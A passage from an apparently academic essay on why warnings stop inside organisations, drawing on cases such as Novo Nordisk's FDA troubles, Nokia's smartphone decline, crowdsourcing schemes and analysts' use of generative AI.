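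Finally, she identifies what the organisation did instead. Reports on failures often record no action when purchase orders, budgets and standard replies would show that people did a good deal. The bicycle company printed a leaflet and ordered 30,000 connectors. The leaflet is useful evidence because its advice about winter storage makes sense only if the company blamed the cold. She then asks whether the missing information would have changed what the organisation did. If the company had already signed a contract for the connectors, the courier's remark might have arrived too late to matter, however well the quality meeting had handled it.

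### Hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was more predictable than it was. It can distort every step of a trace, especially at the start. An investigator who knows that the connectors leaked will search the database for "connector", find the courier's comment and wonder how anyone could have missed it. The agent in November had no reason to search for that word. He had 300 messages that week, and other customers may have been just as sure that the fault lay in the charger or the tyre pressure.

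Suppose that 40 of the 300 messages contained a customer's own diagnosis, and that an engineer needs three hours to test one. Testing them all would take 120 hours a week, the full working time of about three engineers. If one diagnosis in 40 is right, finding each real fault this way takes 120 hours. That may be worthwhile for a fault in 30,000 bicycles, but a trace that includes only the correct diagnosis makes it look as though finding the fault would have taken three hours.

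A reasonable precaution is to collect everything that entered the same channel in the same period, remove whatever people added later, and ask someone who doesn't know the outcome to rank the items by how urgently they need investigation. If the courier's message ranks near the top, people at the time could probably have recognised its importance. If it ranks 25th out of 40, the agent did nothing odd in passing over it. This is only partial protection, because the investigator still chooses the channel and the period knowing what happened.

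The *Sloan* article claims that people can often foresee organisational disasters, and supports this with warning signs at Enron, Barings Bank and Firestone. All three companies had disasters, so to judge how well such signs predict disaster, one would also need to know how many companies had similar signs and came to no harm.

Rare events are particularly hard to learn from. Starbuck (2009), in *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events*, observed that people see many peculiarities and outside influences in such events, which discourages organisations from drawing general lessons. The uncertainty also encourages wishful thinking and reliance on existing beliefs. Investigators are prone to this too, since every organisation has plenty of busy people, who can seem to confirm an attention-based theory the investigator already held.

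### Novo Nordisk's regulatory crisis

Claus Rerup's *Attentional Triangulation* (2009) is one of the best-known attempts to explain a crisis in terms of attention. It uses qualitative evidence covering a long period at Novo Nordisk, a Danish maker of diabetes medicines. In the early 1990s, the company failed to adapt to changing regulations from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It had to withdraw the product it made for the American market and tell its customers there to get their medicine from its main competitor. *Novo Nordisk (A)*, a business-school teaching case by Kamper, Podolny and Roberts (1999), describes the same events.

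Both accounts imply that the relevant information existed inside the firm. Rerup described weak signs of danger that the company could not attend to coherently because people at different levels of the chain of command paid unequal attention to the issues. Kamper and colleagues located the difficulty in communication between the American operations and headquarters in Denmark. These may be the same gap, since a foreign operation normally reports to headquarters, or two different ones. The information stopped on its way into headquarters if American staff understood the new rules but could not get Danish managers to listen, and further up the chain of command if those managers had heard about the rules but their superiors had not. An investigator could tell these apart with the FDA's letters, a list of who received each one, and the minutes of the Danish meetings on production standards.

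Several things may have competed for managers' time. Novo Nordisk had been formed only in 1989, through a merger of two fierce rivals, and combining them must have taken effort. Managers may also have learned from earlier troubles to look elsewhere for danger. *Integrated reporting at Novo Nordisk* (Dey and Burns, 2010) reports that in the early 1970s the consumer advocate Ralph Nader alleged that new detergent enzymes were harming American production workers. The company's sales in the United States fell by half, and managers began to worry about how vulnerable the business was to public opinion. When critics attacked its use of genetically modified organisms in 1990, the company talked to them early, persuaded them to correct their allegations, and recruited one of the main authors, John Elkington, to review its environmental practices.

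Novo Nordisk had become good at listening to campaigners shortly before a regulator forced it to withdraw a product. This sequence is consistent with attention to campaigners having displaced attention to the regulator, but we would need calendars and agendas from the period to show that the same managers had to choose between them.

Judging by the outcome, the move was to keep supplying the American market without making the changes the regulator required. Rerup himself concluded that a company is more likely to identify issues with critical consequences when its attention is stable, vivid and coherent at the same time, a combination he called attentional triangulation.

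### The facilitators

According to Kamper and colleagues, the company responded to the crisis by reaffirming its values, defining a "Novo Nordisk Way of Management" with a list of fundamentals, and creating a group of facilitators to check that every unit followed it. Two of the fundamentals that Dey and Burns reproduce relate directly to attention. Managers must explain how any report they require is actually used, and must make it easy for employees to turn quickly to matters that concern customers.

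The facilitators were experienced staff, usually chosen from senior management posts. They worked in pairs and reviewed each business unit once every three years. They might interview a quarter of a unit's people, then agree on about five actions with its managers and follow these up later. The 50 to 60 reviews a year produced 250 to 300 actions, which the facilitators summarised in a report to executive management and the board. The head of the programme gave the example of a unit whose managers had a good strategy but had not told their staff about it. Interviews can reveal this problem even if the unit's figures look healthy.

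This channel would have had some trouble keeping up with a changing regulation, because a unit could go almost three years between visits. The summary report concentrated on year-to-year trends and on the areas where facilitators had recommended the most actions. A warning from only one unit was therefore unlikely to appear in it, although weak signs of danger often take that form. The report had the same weakness as the bicycle company's bar chart, though the facilitators may well have raised urgent matters separately.

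Accounts also differ on why the company built the channel. Dey and Burns date facilitation to 1996 and connect it with expansion into overseas markets, while Kamper and colleagues present it as a response to the crisis. Both could be right, because the crisis had exposed a problem in managing an overseas operation. Tapestry Networks' *Oversight of corporate culture* (2019) reports that the facilitators were still sending the board a consolidated report every year. Failures can capture an organisation's attention and prompt it to improve, but some organisations lose the knowledge and repeat their mistakes, as Madsen and Desai (2024) note in *Change at Last, but When Does Change Last?*.

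### Three safety reports with dates

A later episode at the same company can be traced more exactly. The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2026) to Novo Nordisk's American subsidiary followed an inspection in January and February 2025. A company must tell the FDA within 15 calendar days about any serious and unexpected adverse event in someone taking its drug, whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused it. The inspectors found reports that the company had received but had not sent to the FDA in time. The FDA collects such reports to find out whether a drug does harm, and none of these reports shows by itself that one did.

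In one case, a consumer taking liraglutide was disabled by a stroke and told the company that the drug was not responsible. Staff read the report and rejected it, because the company's written procedure let them do so when the person reporting ruled out a connection. In another case, a consumer reported the death of a man who had taken semaglutide. The company treated the report as invalid because it had no detail identifying the patient, but the FDA found that detail in the source documents. The information had stopped during data entry, much as the courier's remark did.

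The third report, of suicidal thoughts in a consumer taking semaglutide, arrived on 9 December 2024. It entered medical review on 16 December, ahead of the company's schedule, which allowed reports until the ninth day to enter review and until the tenth to complete it. No reviewer dealt with it until 3 February, 49 days later, after the inspectors had noticed it. The company submitted it on 5 February, six weeks past the deadline.

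The cases looked alike to the regulator because a report was missing in each. Inside the company, the reports had stopped at different points (a rule, a form and a queue), and a remedy for one would do little for the others. The company had already switched call-centre contractors in October 2023 after finding that identifiers were going missing under the previous one, but valid reports continued to be rejected for the same reason.

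The company had also discovered the fault in its written procedure through an internal investigation opened in April 2024, which identified the procedure as a root cause. The investigators closed the case that December without removing the faulty definition from the current version or confirming that the missing reports had gone to the FDA. The accurate diagnosis therefore also stopped within the process responsible for correcting such faults.

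According to the company's analysis, the definition agreed with foreign regulators' rules but not with American ones. This resembles the trouble of the early 1990s, but two episodes three decades apart, in a company that sells in most countries, are weak evidence of a pattern. After the warning, Novo Nordisk (2026) said that it had taken measures to address the FDA's observations and would continue to do so. The FDA complained that the company had not explained in enough detail why reports stayed in medical review for so long. Dates can show where a report waited but not why, because they would be the same whether reviewers were overworked or nobody had assigned the report to a reviewer.

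### Channels that join levels at General Electric

Novo Nordisk sent people out from the centre to question its units. Joseph and Ocasio (2012) described another arrangement in *Architecture, attention, and adaptation in the multibusiness firm*, a history of how General Electric governed its businesses from 1951 to 2001. They examined how the corporate office and the business units came to attend to the same issues, and highlighted what they called cross-level channels, in which people from both levels deal with matters together. Earlier work on corporations with separate divisions had largely overlooked these channels. They linked the channels to coordination between the two levels and to adaptive change in the business units.

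The meeting probably loses less information than a chain of reports. Suppose information passes upwards through four people, each of whom keeps a certain detail in the summary four times out of five. The detail will reach the top about 41 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), even though everyone is fairly careful. If the person who knows the detail is in the room with the executive, it has to survive only one summary, and the executive can ask about it. But twelve people meeting for three hours use 36 hours of working time, and they can cover only a few issues.

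Joseph and colleagues' review of newer work contrasts General Electric, where designing the channels was mostly up to senior executives, with Ericsson, where staff rebuilt them from below. Cai and Canales (2023) point out that the General Electric study and a study of Nokia both explain the outcome mainly by organisational structure.

A fifty-year history allows comparisons between periods within one company, which a study of a single crisis can't offer. But a company's markets, technology and leaders also change over fifty years. Joseph and Ocasio developed their theory from General Electric's history, so that history can't serve as an independent test of it. Studying the routes between levels doesn't establish what happened to any particular warning, which would require tracing that warning.

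Kudesia and Lang's *Toward an attention-based view of crises* combined 80 qualitative case studies of 42 crises. Such studies are good at showing the order of events, how people understood them and how everyday practices shaped what they noticed. But even a large collection of crises cannot show how often similar practices exist in organisations that never have one.

### Measuring attention from what managers say

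Studies of many firms can include those that avoided trouble, but researchers then need a measure of attention that works for every firm. Most cannot sit in on meetings at hundreds of companies, so they often measure attention from text. In *Attentional engagement and strategic responses to discontinuous environmental change*, a study of American banks, Mack, Cho and Yi (2024) distinguished two properties of attention: focus, the extent to which it concentrates on particular matters, and consistency, the extent to which it stays on them over time.

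An invented example shows how focus and consistency can differ. Suppose a bank's managers devote 60 per cent of their remarks to investors in one quarter to property loans, 20 per cent to deposits and 20 per cent to costs. One common measure of focus is the sum of the squared shares, which here is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44. Equal shares would give 0.33, and talk about a single subject would give 1. In the next quarter, the managers devote 10 per cent to property loans, 30 per cent to deposits and 60 per cent to costs. Their focus rises slightly, to 0.46, but half of their remarks have moved to different subjects, so their consistency, measured as the share that stayed on the same subjects, is 50 per cent.

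Mack and colleagues used the two properties to explain how banks responded to the housing crisis that emerged at the end of 2006. A bank could maintain the status quo, reinforce it, hedge, or break with it by cutting property loans. Banks with focused and consistent managers broke with it more often. The proposed explanation is that managers who stay with a few issues can learn about them in depth and reason about them deliberately, so they understand a sudden change better when it comes.

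The result is plausible, but the causation could partly run the other way. Managers who have already decided to cut property lending will have a lot to say about it each quarter. Measuring what they said before the cut reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because people often decide some time before they act.

Text has advantages over interviews. Managers spoke the words before anyone knew the outcome, so hindsight cannot alter them, and a researcher can apply the same count to every bank, including those that did well. Text also makes large studies possible. Boynton (2024), in the same special issue, used transcripts of quarterly investor calls from 2003 to 2017 to measure whether managers were thinking about the short or the long term. Boynton found that, among firms whose patents drew on a broad range of knowledge, those with a longer-term outlook were more likely to turn their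 technology into growth.

However, managers choose their words for the audience. A chief executive who is worried about property loans may avoid mentioning them to investors, and one who has barely thought about them may read out a paragraph on them that somebody else wrote. The transcripts also cover only a few people at the top. If a loan officer in Florida noticed in 2005 that borrowers were lying about their incomes, a count of the chief executive's words would not show whether the officer told anyone or where the report stopped. Researchers would have to trace that through the bank's own records.

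*Attention constraints and financial inclusion* used timestamps from the screening of about 146,000 retail loans at one of China's largest national banks to study how limits on attention affected poorer borrowers. The timestamps record what happened to each application, so they don't depend on what managers chose to tell investors. They are still an indirect measure of attention, because an officer with an application open for twenty minutes may have been studying it or talking on the telephone.

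## Testing whether attention was the cause

A trace can show that the courier's remark about grease stopped in a comments box, but not why it stopped there. The customer-service agent may have been too busy to think about it. Or he may have decided that it wasn't worth his time, failed to see what it meant, expected no thanks for passing it on, or had good reason to doubt it. Researchers have studied each of these possibilities separately, often without reference to Ocasio. Before attributing the failure to attention, an investigator needs to know what she would expect to see if one of the other explanations were true.

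### Neglect that is worth its cost

Economists have a theory in which people can overlook information without making a mistake. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) assumed that what a person observes can affect her actions only through a communication channel of finite capacity. "Channel" here is an engineering term for a link that carries information, not Ocasio's term for meetings and reports. The constraint is I(X;S) ≤ κ, where X is the state of the world, S is what the person takes in about it, and κ is the channel's capacity. I(X;S), the mutual information of X and S, is the average amount by which S reduces her uncertainty about X.

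Suppose the bicycle motors could be cutting out for any of four equally likely reasons: the cold, the charger, the connector or the motor itself. This uncertainty amounts to two bits, because two well-chosen yes-or-no questions would settle it. If κ is one bit, an engineer can narrow the list to two causes but not to one, though she can still choose how to use her capacity. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) explains that Sims supposed people obtain the signal most valuable for their decision among all those within their capacity. If the connector is the only part the company can still change, the engineer should ask whether the connector is to blame. This takes about 0.8 bits, because the answer is probably no. She may never learn which of the other three causes was responsible, but she doesn't need to know that for this decision.

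*Rational Inattention*, a review of the field by Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), mostly uses a version in which each unit of information has a cost, λ, instead of a fixed limit. People then make random errors, but fewer when more depends on the answer. Suppose the connector is as likely to leak as not, and a wrong choice in either direction costs the company v. The chance of choosing correctly is e^(v/λ) / (1 + e^(v/λ)). This is 73 per cent when v equals λ, 88 per cent when v is twice λ, and 98 per cent when v is four times λ.

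Neglect of this kind should therefore shrink as the stakes rise, and some evidence suggests that it does. The review describes Coibion and colleagues' (2018) survey of managers in New Zealand firms. Managers had more accurate views of the economy if they expected to change their prices soon or faced more competitors. They also made smaller errors about the variables they had called important to their business.

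Sims and Ocasio agree that attention is scarce but differ over whether neglect is a failure. In a model by Dessein and colleagues (2016), a firm with scarce attention does best by concentrating coordination on a limited number of tasks. An investigator therefore has to compare the neglected item with whatever received attention instead, as with the quality meeting's six minutes for complaints. She also has to decide whose interests to consider, because an agent who gets a bonus for closing complaints quickly may allocate his attention well for himself but badly for the company.

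Bits are an awkward measure of office work, however. In the formula, skipping irrelevant material takes no attention, but an agent has to open a letter to find out that it is irrelevant. The formula also makes similar situations no harder to tell apart than very different ones. Dean and Neligh (2019) showed people a hundred red and blue balls on a screen and paid them according to their choices and the mix of colours. People's attention responded to the stakes, but a different cost function would have explained some of their choices better. One possible reason is that 49 blue balls are much harder to tell from 51 than 10 are from 90.

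### Information that more time would not help people use

*Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (Feldman and March, 1981) argues that some organisations gather information that nobody intends to use. Eight to Late (2012), a blog that summarises the article, describes decision-makers who put considerable time and effort into collecting information and then ignore it when they make decisions. A thick file makes the person who commissioned it look competent to colleagues, whether or not she reads it.

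Feldman and March also had more ordinary explanations for unread files. Organisations monitor their surroundings for surprises, so much of what they collect relates to no particular decision. The people who supply information often have a stake in the outcome, so decision-makers learn to discount it. Someone who keeps a file only for show will leave it unread even in a quiet week, and may keep asking for more information. They may also have commissioned the file after making up their mind, which the dates would show.

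Other information goes unused because the person who receives it doesn't know enough to understand it. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal (1990) used the term "absorptive capacity" for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm's people already know. A purchasing officer with a free afternoon could reread the courier's letter without realising that the grease was keeping water out, while the connector's designer might realise it in a minute. If missing knowledge is the problem, a better-informed reader will help, but a lighter workload won't. Maćkowiak and colleagues cite a study by Fuster and colleagues (2019), which put information directly in front of people and found that those with poor numeracy made less use of it in revising their beliefs.

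People may also avoid information because they expect to dislike it. A manager might leave a report unopened because she suspects it describes a fault she would then have to deal with. This is deliberate ignorance, and investors' login records give some idea of how to recognise it. Sicherman and colleagues (2016) found that logins fell after the market declined, and that investors paid less attention when a common index of market volatility was high. Olafsson and Pagel (2017) found that people were considerably more likely to log in when they expected a higher balance. Rational inattention doesn't readily explain this pattern, because it generally implies that people look harder when they are more uncertain. A heavy workload doesn't explain it either, unless investors happen to be busier whenever the market falls.

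Finally, someone may understand the information but have no power or reason to act on it. *Unpriced Internal Externalities and Structural Inefficiency in Organizations* (van de Poll, 2026) lists authority, incentives, information and measurement among the reasons why a decision may leave out some of its consequences. For example, a department may judge a reporting requirement by the information it receives, without counting the time other departments spend on the reports. Van de Poll draws on Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), who showed that how people divide their effort among tasks depends on how their employer measures and rewards each one.

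Incentives are difficult to separate from attention because Ocasio made people's interests part of his model. A bonus for closing complaints may stop the agent from reading the comments at all, in which case the incentive works through his attention. Or he may read them, recognise a design fault and keep quiet because a reopened complaint would worsen his figures. The investigator therefore has to find out what the agent knew at the time. If he described the fault accurately to a colleague, he had attended to it.

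### When the information was not good enough

An investigator also has to consider whether an attentive person would have acted differently. Suppose that ignoring a real leak would cost the bicycle company £300,000 in repairs. Sealing 30,000 connectors at 40 pence each would cost £12,000, so the seals are worth buying only if the chance of a leak is above 4 per cent. If one customer diagnosis in 40 is right, the chance based on the courier's letter alone is 2.5 per cent, and a committee that gave the letter its full attention would have been right to refuse the seals on that evidence.

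An engineer could have tested the diagnosis in three hours, which at £50 an hour would have cost £150. A 2.5 per cent chance of saving £288,000 was worth £7,200. So the company had an excuse for not fitting the seals in November, because its information was poor, but not for failing to run the test.

### Nokia and the iPhone

Nokia's defeat in smartphones shows how hard it can be to distinguish these explanations. Its share of world smartphone sales fell from 49 per cent in 2007 to 34 per cent in 2010, while Apple's rose from 3 to 16 per cent. In *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, Vuori and Huy (2016) tried to explain why Nokia had no good response to the iPhone. They conducted 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts between November 2012 and February 2014.

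Nokia's leaders had noticed the threat from the iPhone. They knew about the phone roughly a year before its launch and had fairly good specifications for it. When a middle manager pointed out that Nokia had no touch screens in development, the chief executive forwarded the message to his subordinates, writing "Please take action on this." A close colleague recalled that the chief executive followed the matter up in every executive meeting. Confidential documents from the time confirmed that top managers gave it high priority.

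Information about the state of Nokia's own software did not reach top managers. Middle managers promised delivery dates that they privately doubted. One recalled a supervisor telling people to move the points on a chart to give a better impression. Another noticed an impossible deadline in a meeting, felt his heart race at the thought of challenging it, and said nothing. One unit that expected to be late waited for another to admit a delay first. A top manager remembered that phones released one or two years late had always been described as one or two months from completion. Because completion always seemed so close, nobody began improvements that would have taken six months.

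Vuori and Huy attributed this silence to fear. Top managers dealt with competitors and investors, and feared them. They pressed for faster work without fully revealing how serious the threat was. Middle managers carried out orders, and mostly feared their superiors and each other. They had heard many stories of executives shouting at people, and one executive had struck a table so hard that fruit flew off it. A software manager who objected to unrealistic plans lost some of his responsibilities, while top managers favoured people who promised more. Few middle managers feared Apple. Several thought the iPhone was a bad phone because it lacked 3G, the faster mobile connection of the time, and Nokia's executives made similar remarks in public.

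The researchers inferred fear when someone described possible harm to himself and doubted that he could prevent it, or when he mentioned fear or its physical signs directly. They later asked 27 people whether they had meant the emotion or were using the word loosely, and 22 said the emotion. They also sent a summary of their findings to 331 former managers and invited disagreement. Of the 37 who replied, 34 confirmed the main findings.

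That is a low response rate, and people may find it easier to say they were frightened than that they were ambitious or dishonest. But the account doesn't rely only on memories, because the researchers also found personal notes from 2005 to 2007 and a 2007 news article that described fear among Nokia's staff. One manager's explanation is also hard to reconcile with calculated self-interest, because he knew that concealing a problem would hurt him more later and compared his delay to putting off a visit to the dentist.

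Inattention does not explain why the middle managers withheld warnings. They had noticed the delays, understood them and discussed among themselves whether to report them. They were afraid to speak up, and a lighter workload would not have changed that. The top managers were giving the project plenty of attention, and the software units had direct contact with them, so a missing channel doesn't explain the silence either. However, the top managers lacked the knowledge to see through false reports. By their own account, nobody in the top team had real competence in software. One software manager said that a competent person could tell what remained to be done by trying out a prototype. Vuori and Huy contrasted the top managers with Steve Jobs, whose staff at Apple also feared him but could not mislead him about the technology. This comparison is informal, and the researchers did not study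 Apple in the same way.

The attention-based explanation fits other parts of Nokia's story better. Nokia ran 40 to 50 product programmes a year, and each made demands on the people who maintained Symbian, its main smartphone operating system. Work on the next phone crowded out the long-term work that Symbian needed. Top managers also deliberately kept middle managers focused on their tasks, so only a small group understood how good rival products had become.

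Vuori and Huy argued that the distribution of attention produced the two kinds of fear, which then prevented people from combining what they knew. They did not present fear as an alternative to Ocasio's theory. Cai and Canales likewise describe Nokia as struggling to integrate attention, though they recognise that shared emotions played a part. In a 2024 article summarised by Joseph and colleagues, Vuori argued that emotion helped determine how intensely and for how long people attend to an issue.

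Both explanations can be right because they concern different steps in the process. The division of attention may explain why middle managers feared their bosses more than Apple, and that fear explains why they did not pass the warnings on. But only the neglect of Symbian counts as a failure to allocate attention, and only partly. More time to read would not have helped Nokia's executives, because the reports they received were false.

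One manager thought Nokia had needed a "truth commission", where people could speak without fear of punishment. Nokia never tried this, but it would have changed the consequences of honesty without changing anyone's workload, so a flood of warnings would have been good evidence that fear had kept people quiet. In *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions During Strategy Making*, Vuori and Huy (2022) found that other groups helped top managers contain their first emotional reactions to strategic options as Nokia moved from phones to networks. They don't claim in their 2016 article that fear was the only cause of the company's decline, and a single case could not have established that.

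### The circularity objection

An investigator who infers what a firm attended to from what it did can't then use attention to explain what it did. Nokia's managers failed to combine what they knew, but that alone doesn't show that attention was the cause. Similarly, we can't explain the bicycle company's leaflet about winter storage by saying its attention was on the cold if the leaflet is our only evidence of that attention. To explain the leaflet by what the committee believed, the investigator needs other evidence of that belief, such as the minutes.

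Ocasio defines attention so broadly, from noticing an issue to spending time and effort on an answer, that it is easy to argue in a circle. According to Joseph and colleagues, the theory defines strategy as the pattern of a firm's attention to issues and to action alternatives, including projects and programmes. If working on a project counts as attending to it, then firms necessarily attend to the projects they pursue, and no observation could show otherwise. Ocasio added to the difficulty in 2011 by using the term "attentional selection" for both a cause and its result.

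The circularity objection applies only when nobody has measured attention separately from the decision, so it doesn't defeat the whole theory. An investigator can still test Ocasio's claim that a firm's structure directs attention, for example by changing the order of a committee's agenda and seeing whether its decisions change.

Bartoš and colleagues (2016) measured attention in an experiment described by Maćkowiak and colleagues. They answered job and rental advertisements by email under invented names, which they varied at random. Each email linked to a CV or personal website, so the researchers could see whether the employer or landlord opened it and how much information the recipient gathered before accepting or rejecting the applicant.

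In theory, an employer who can choose among many good applicants should read less about someone from a negatively stereotyped group, because more reading is unlikely to change his mind. A landlord who accepts most applicants should read more about the same person, looking for a reason to refuse. Both habits make rejection more likely, so rejections alone could not show who had received more attention. The results agreed with this theory, and people did not pay less attention to the stereotyped group everywhere.

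Even with a separate measure of attention, the direction of cause may be unclear. Mondria and colleagues (2010) used internet searches to measure American investors' attention to foreign countries. They found that investing in a country led people to search for it, and that searching for it also led them to invest. They needed a statistical technique to separate the two effects.

### Changing one thing at a time

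An experiment can avoid some of these problems, because the investigator decides what changes. To test the effect of workload, she could write twenty letters like the courier's, each with a correct diagnosis, and distribute them at random among agents who receive 300 messages a week and agents who receive 150. If the busier agents forwarded two of their ten letters and the others forwarded seven, workload probably made the difference, although she would want more letters to be sure. Comparing busy and quiet weeks is easier but less reliable, because customers may write about different things at Christmas. Huang and colleagues (2020) used such natural variation in retail lending to examine how loan officers' effort and approval rates varied with how short of time the officers were that day.

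Even agents who allocate their attention well will drop their least valuable work when they are busy, so an effect of workload would not prove that the agents had allocated their attention badly. To test that, the investigator has to look at which letters the busy agents dropped and what they did instead.

Delivering information through a different channel can show whether people would have used it had it reached them that way. Coibion and colleagues gave some of the New Zealand managers recent economic figures and the central bank's inflation target, all already public. Managers who lowered their inflation forecasts as a result then reduced employment and investment, compared with both their earlier plans and a control group. They had evidently been able to understand the figures and act on them. However, a researcher who hands someone a figure also implies that it matters, and a manager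 who could read the same figure in a newspaper gets no such signal.

Rewards are harder to interpret, because they can change both what people notice and what they do about it. Gaglianone and colleagues (2019) studied Brazilian forecasters who could update their inflation forecasts any day but took part in a monthly contest. On contest days, many more of them updated, and their forecasts were much more accurate. The contest seems to have made them study information they could have studied earlier. At Nokia, a reward for honesty might have produced better reports without anyone studying anything, so the investigator should record reading time as well as results.

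Researchers can test whether the information was good enough by giving a machine the same inputs that people had, as they have done with financial analysts. *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (van de Poll, 2026) distinguishes the value a decision loses through incomplete information from the value it loses through restricted evaluation. Suppose perfect knowledge of the connectors would have saved the bicycle company £288,000, a machine using only November's files would have saved £200,000, and the committee saved nothing. The gaps in the files then account for £88,000 of the loss, and the way people used the files accounts for the other £200,000.

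If the model does better than the committee, the files were good enough, but the committee's trouble could still have been attention, knowledge, incentives or fear. The model has no bonus or boss, and its training may include more electrical engineering than the purchasing officer studied. The investigator must also choose a model whose training data ends before the outcome became public, because otherwise it may simply reproduce the answer.

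| Test | Result that favours attention | Result that favours another explanation | What to expect at Nokia if fear stopped the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary the workload and keep the information the same | People use more of the information when they have less to do | Use stays the same, which suggests missing knowledge, authority or incentive, or information gathered for show | With fewer product programmes, the software improves but managers still hide delays |
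| Move the item to another channel | The same people use it when it comes first on the agenda or reaches them separately | They still ignore it, or it gets through only when the sender is anonymous | Executives learn of the delays from anonymous reports |
| Change the reward and keep the workload the same | People spend longer reading and then use more of what they read | Use rises without extra reading, which suggests that they already knew; or nothing changes, which suggests missing knowledge or poor information | Managers report delays they already knew about once honesty no longer threatens their jobs |
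| Give the same inputs to a machine | The machine finds what people missed, and so do the people when they have more time | The machine does no better, which suggests poor information; or it does better but extra time doesn't help the people | From the official reports, the machine predicts an early launch; from the engineers' own records, it predicts a delay |

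## How a larger supply changes what gets used

If twice as many letters reach a customer-service desk and nobody hires more staff, more letters will go unread. Studies of suggestion schemes, company databases and financial analysts indicate that when supply outgrows attention, people often choose a different mixture of information to look at. They may also make worse use of what they look at. AI systems can increase the supply of information very quickly.

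### Suggestions from outsiders

Organisations have asked strangers for ideas for centuries. *Why some crowdsourcing efforts work and others don't* (Dahlander and Piezunka, 2017) gives the example of the British Parliament, which asked strangers for a solution to the longitude problem. Companies and city governments now collect suggestions online, often hoping to learn something their own staff don't know. Researchers call this search for knowledge outside the organisation "distant search".

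In *Distant search, narrow attention*, Piezunka and Dahlander (2015) studied how 922 organisations responded over time to 105,127 suggestions from outsiders, an average of 114 each. The data came from a leading provider of crowdsourcing software. The organisations ranged from city governments to companies in 14 industries, according to *Crowdsourcing Is Not a Numbers Game*, an INSEAD Knowledge article in which Piezunka describes the research.

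The researchers studied how distance and crowding affected which suggestions got an organisation's attention. They distinguished three kinds of distance and used text and network analysis to judge how novel each suggestion was for the organisation that received it. Content distance concerns what the suggestion is about. For a bicycle company, a lighter frame is a familiar idea and hourly bicycle rental is a distant one. Structural distance concerns the suggestion's position in a network, and personal distance concerns whether the organisation knows the contributor. Crowding means that the pool of suggestions is large relative to the attention available to assess it.

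Each kind of distance independently reduced the chance that an organisation would pay attention to a suggestion, though some had a larger effect than others. These effects became stronger as the number of suggestions grew, so organisations that had gone looking for unfamiliar knowledge increasingly favoured familiar suggestions.

An invented example shows how crowding can strengthen the effect of distance. Suppose a company can consider 15 suggestions a month. From a pool of 50 familiar and 50 distant suggestions, it considers ten familiar ones and five distant ones. The pool then grows tenfold. If crowding reduced every suggestion's chances in the same proportion, the company would still consider ten and five. If crowding also makes it favour the familiar more strongly, it might consider 13 and two. A distant suggestion's chance of being considered has then fallen from 10 per cent to 0.4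 per cent, and the company considers fewer distant suggestions than it did before the pool grew. If it hired enough people to consider 60 suggestions a month, it might consider more distant ones than before, although each would still have a lower chance than in the original pool.

Piezunka compares the organisations with someone who returns from a week's holiday to a full inbox and answers the easiest messages first. He also says that many organisations feel pressure to act on a fixed percentage of suggestions. With a target of 5 per cent, a rise from 100 suggestions to 1,000 means acting on 50 instead of five, and employees can reach the target sooner by choosing ideas that are easy to carry out. In that case the quota is partly the cause, and giving employees more time to read might not change what they choose.

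Favouring familiar ideas isn't always a mistake. The data record which suggestions organisations attended to, but not what the ignored ones were worth, and a city government may be right to pass over a proposal for a cable car. A preference that grows with crowding is harder to defend, since a good suggestion doesn't become worse when other people send in theirs. However, a scheme may attract more people who know little about the organisation as it becomes popular, which would make the distant suggestions in a crowded pool poorer on average.

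Greve (2015) concludes in *Online Suggestion Boxes* that a distant idea in a crowded pool has to be truly exceptional before anyone uses it. Dahlander and Piezunka (2014) suggest in *Companies failing to tap full potential of crowdsourcing* that firms might fail to innovate because of their success in generating new knowledge. This is a reasonable conjecture, but a firm that ignores many suggestions may still innovate, because it may find new ideas elsewhere or need only one of the few distant suggestions it does consider.

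### Documents competing for readers

The people who supply information can also respond to crowding. Haas and Hansen (2001), in *Competing for Attention in Knowledge Markets*, studied a management consulting company whose internal groups put documents into electronic databases for colleagues to use. They measured the attention each group received by how much its database was used each month. Groups that covered the same subjects as many others got less use, but they could counter this by supplying documents selectively and concentrating on a narrower range of subjects. Haas and Hansen called this a paradox: "the less information a supplier offered, the more it was used".

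They explained it by reputation. Suppose one group's database holds 20 documents, of which 15 are useful, and another's holds 100, of which 30 are useful. The second group has supplied twice as many useful documents, but a consultant who opens four at random from each database can expect to find about three useful ones in the smaller and only about one in the larger. She can't assess a database without reading its documents, so she relies on past experience and returns to the smaller one.

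Being selective helped some groups but not others. The research covered 43 practice groups, according to *Information overload* (2009), a blog post that summarises it. Selective groups did better on subjects that many groups covered, such as cost management. When few groups covered a subject, such as call centres or hospital service delivery, they did better by supplying a wide range of documents, and became known as the group to consult on it. A colleague with a question about call centres had nowhere else to look, so she had more reason to search through the group's documents.

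These results come from one company and are more than twenty years old, and use of a database is only a rough guide to its value. Groups that supplied fewer documents may also have written better ones. The results also don't show that the company as a whole would benefit if every group supplied less. Readers can't use documents that nobody uploads, and those who moved to a selective group's database may have stopped using another group's.

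The consultants chose when to search, whereas an employee sorting suggestions has to deal with whatever arrives. Both can save time by relying on familiar kinds of ideas or trusted suppliers, but either habit makes it hard for a new source to get their attention.

### AI and the financial analysts

Suggestion schemes and databases show what people select from a large supply, but not whether they make good decisions with it. Financial analysts are useful for studying this because their forecasts of companies' earnings can be compared with the figures the companies later announce.

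*Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) studies what happened after FactSet, a financial data company, added generative AI to its platform. On 14 December 2023, FactSet announced Mercury, which let subscribers query its databases in ordinary language and could produce charts and presentations automatically. Existing subscribers paid nothing extra. Analysts' reports name their data sources, so the researchers could identify which reports had used FactSet.

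The researchers collected 162,862 reports on American companies, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They kept those they could match to a new earnings forecast and whose analysts had published both before and after Mercury's launch. Some reports cover several companies, so they counted each pair of report and company separately. This gave 46,853 pairs, spanning 2,443 companies and 413 teams of analysts at 21 brokerages.

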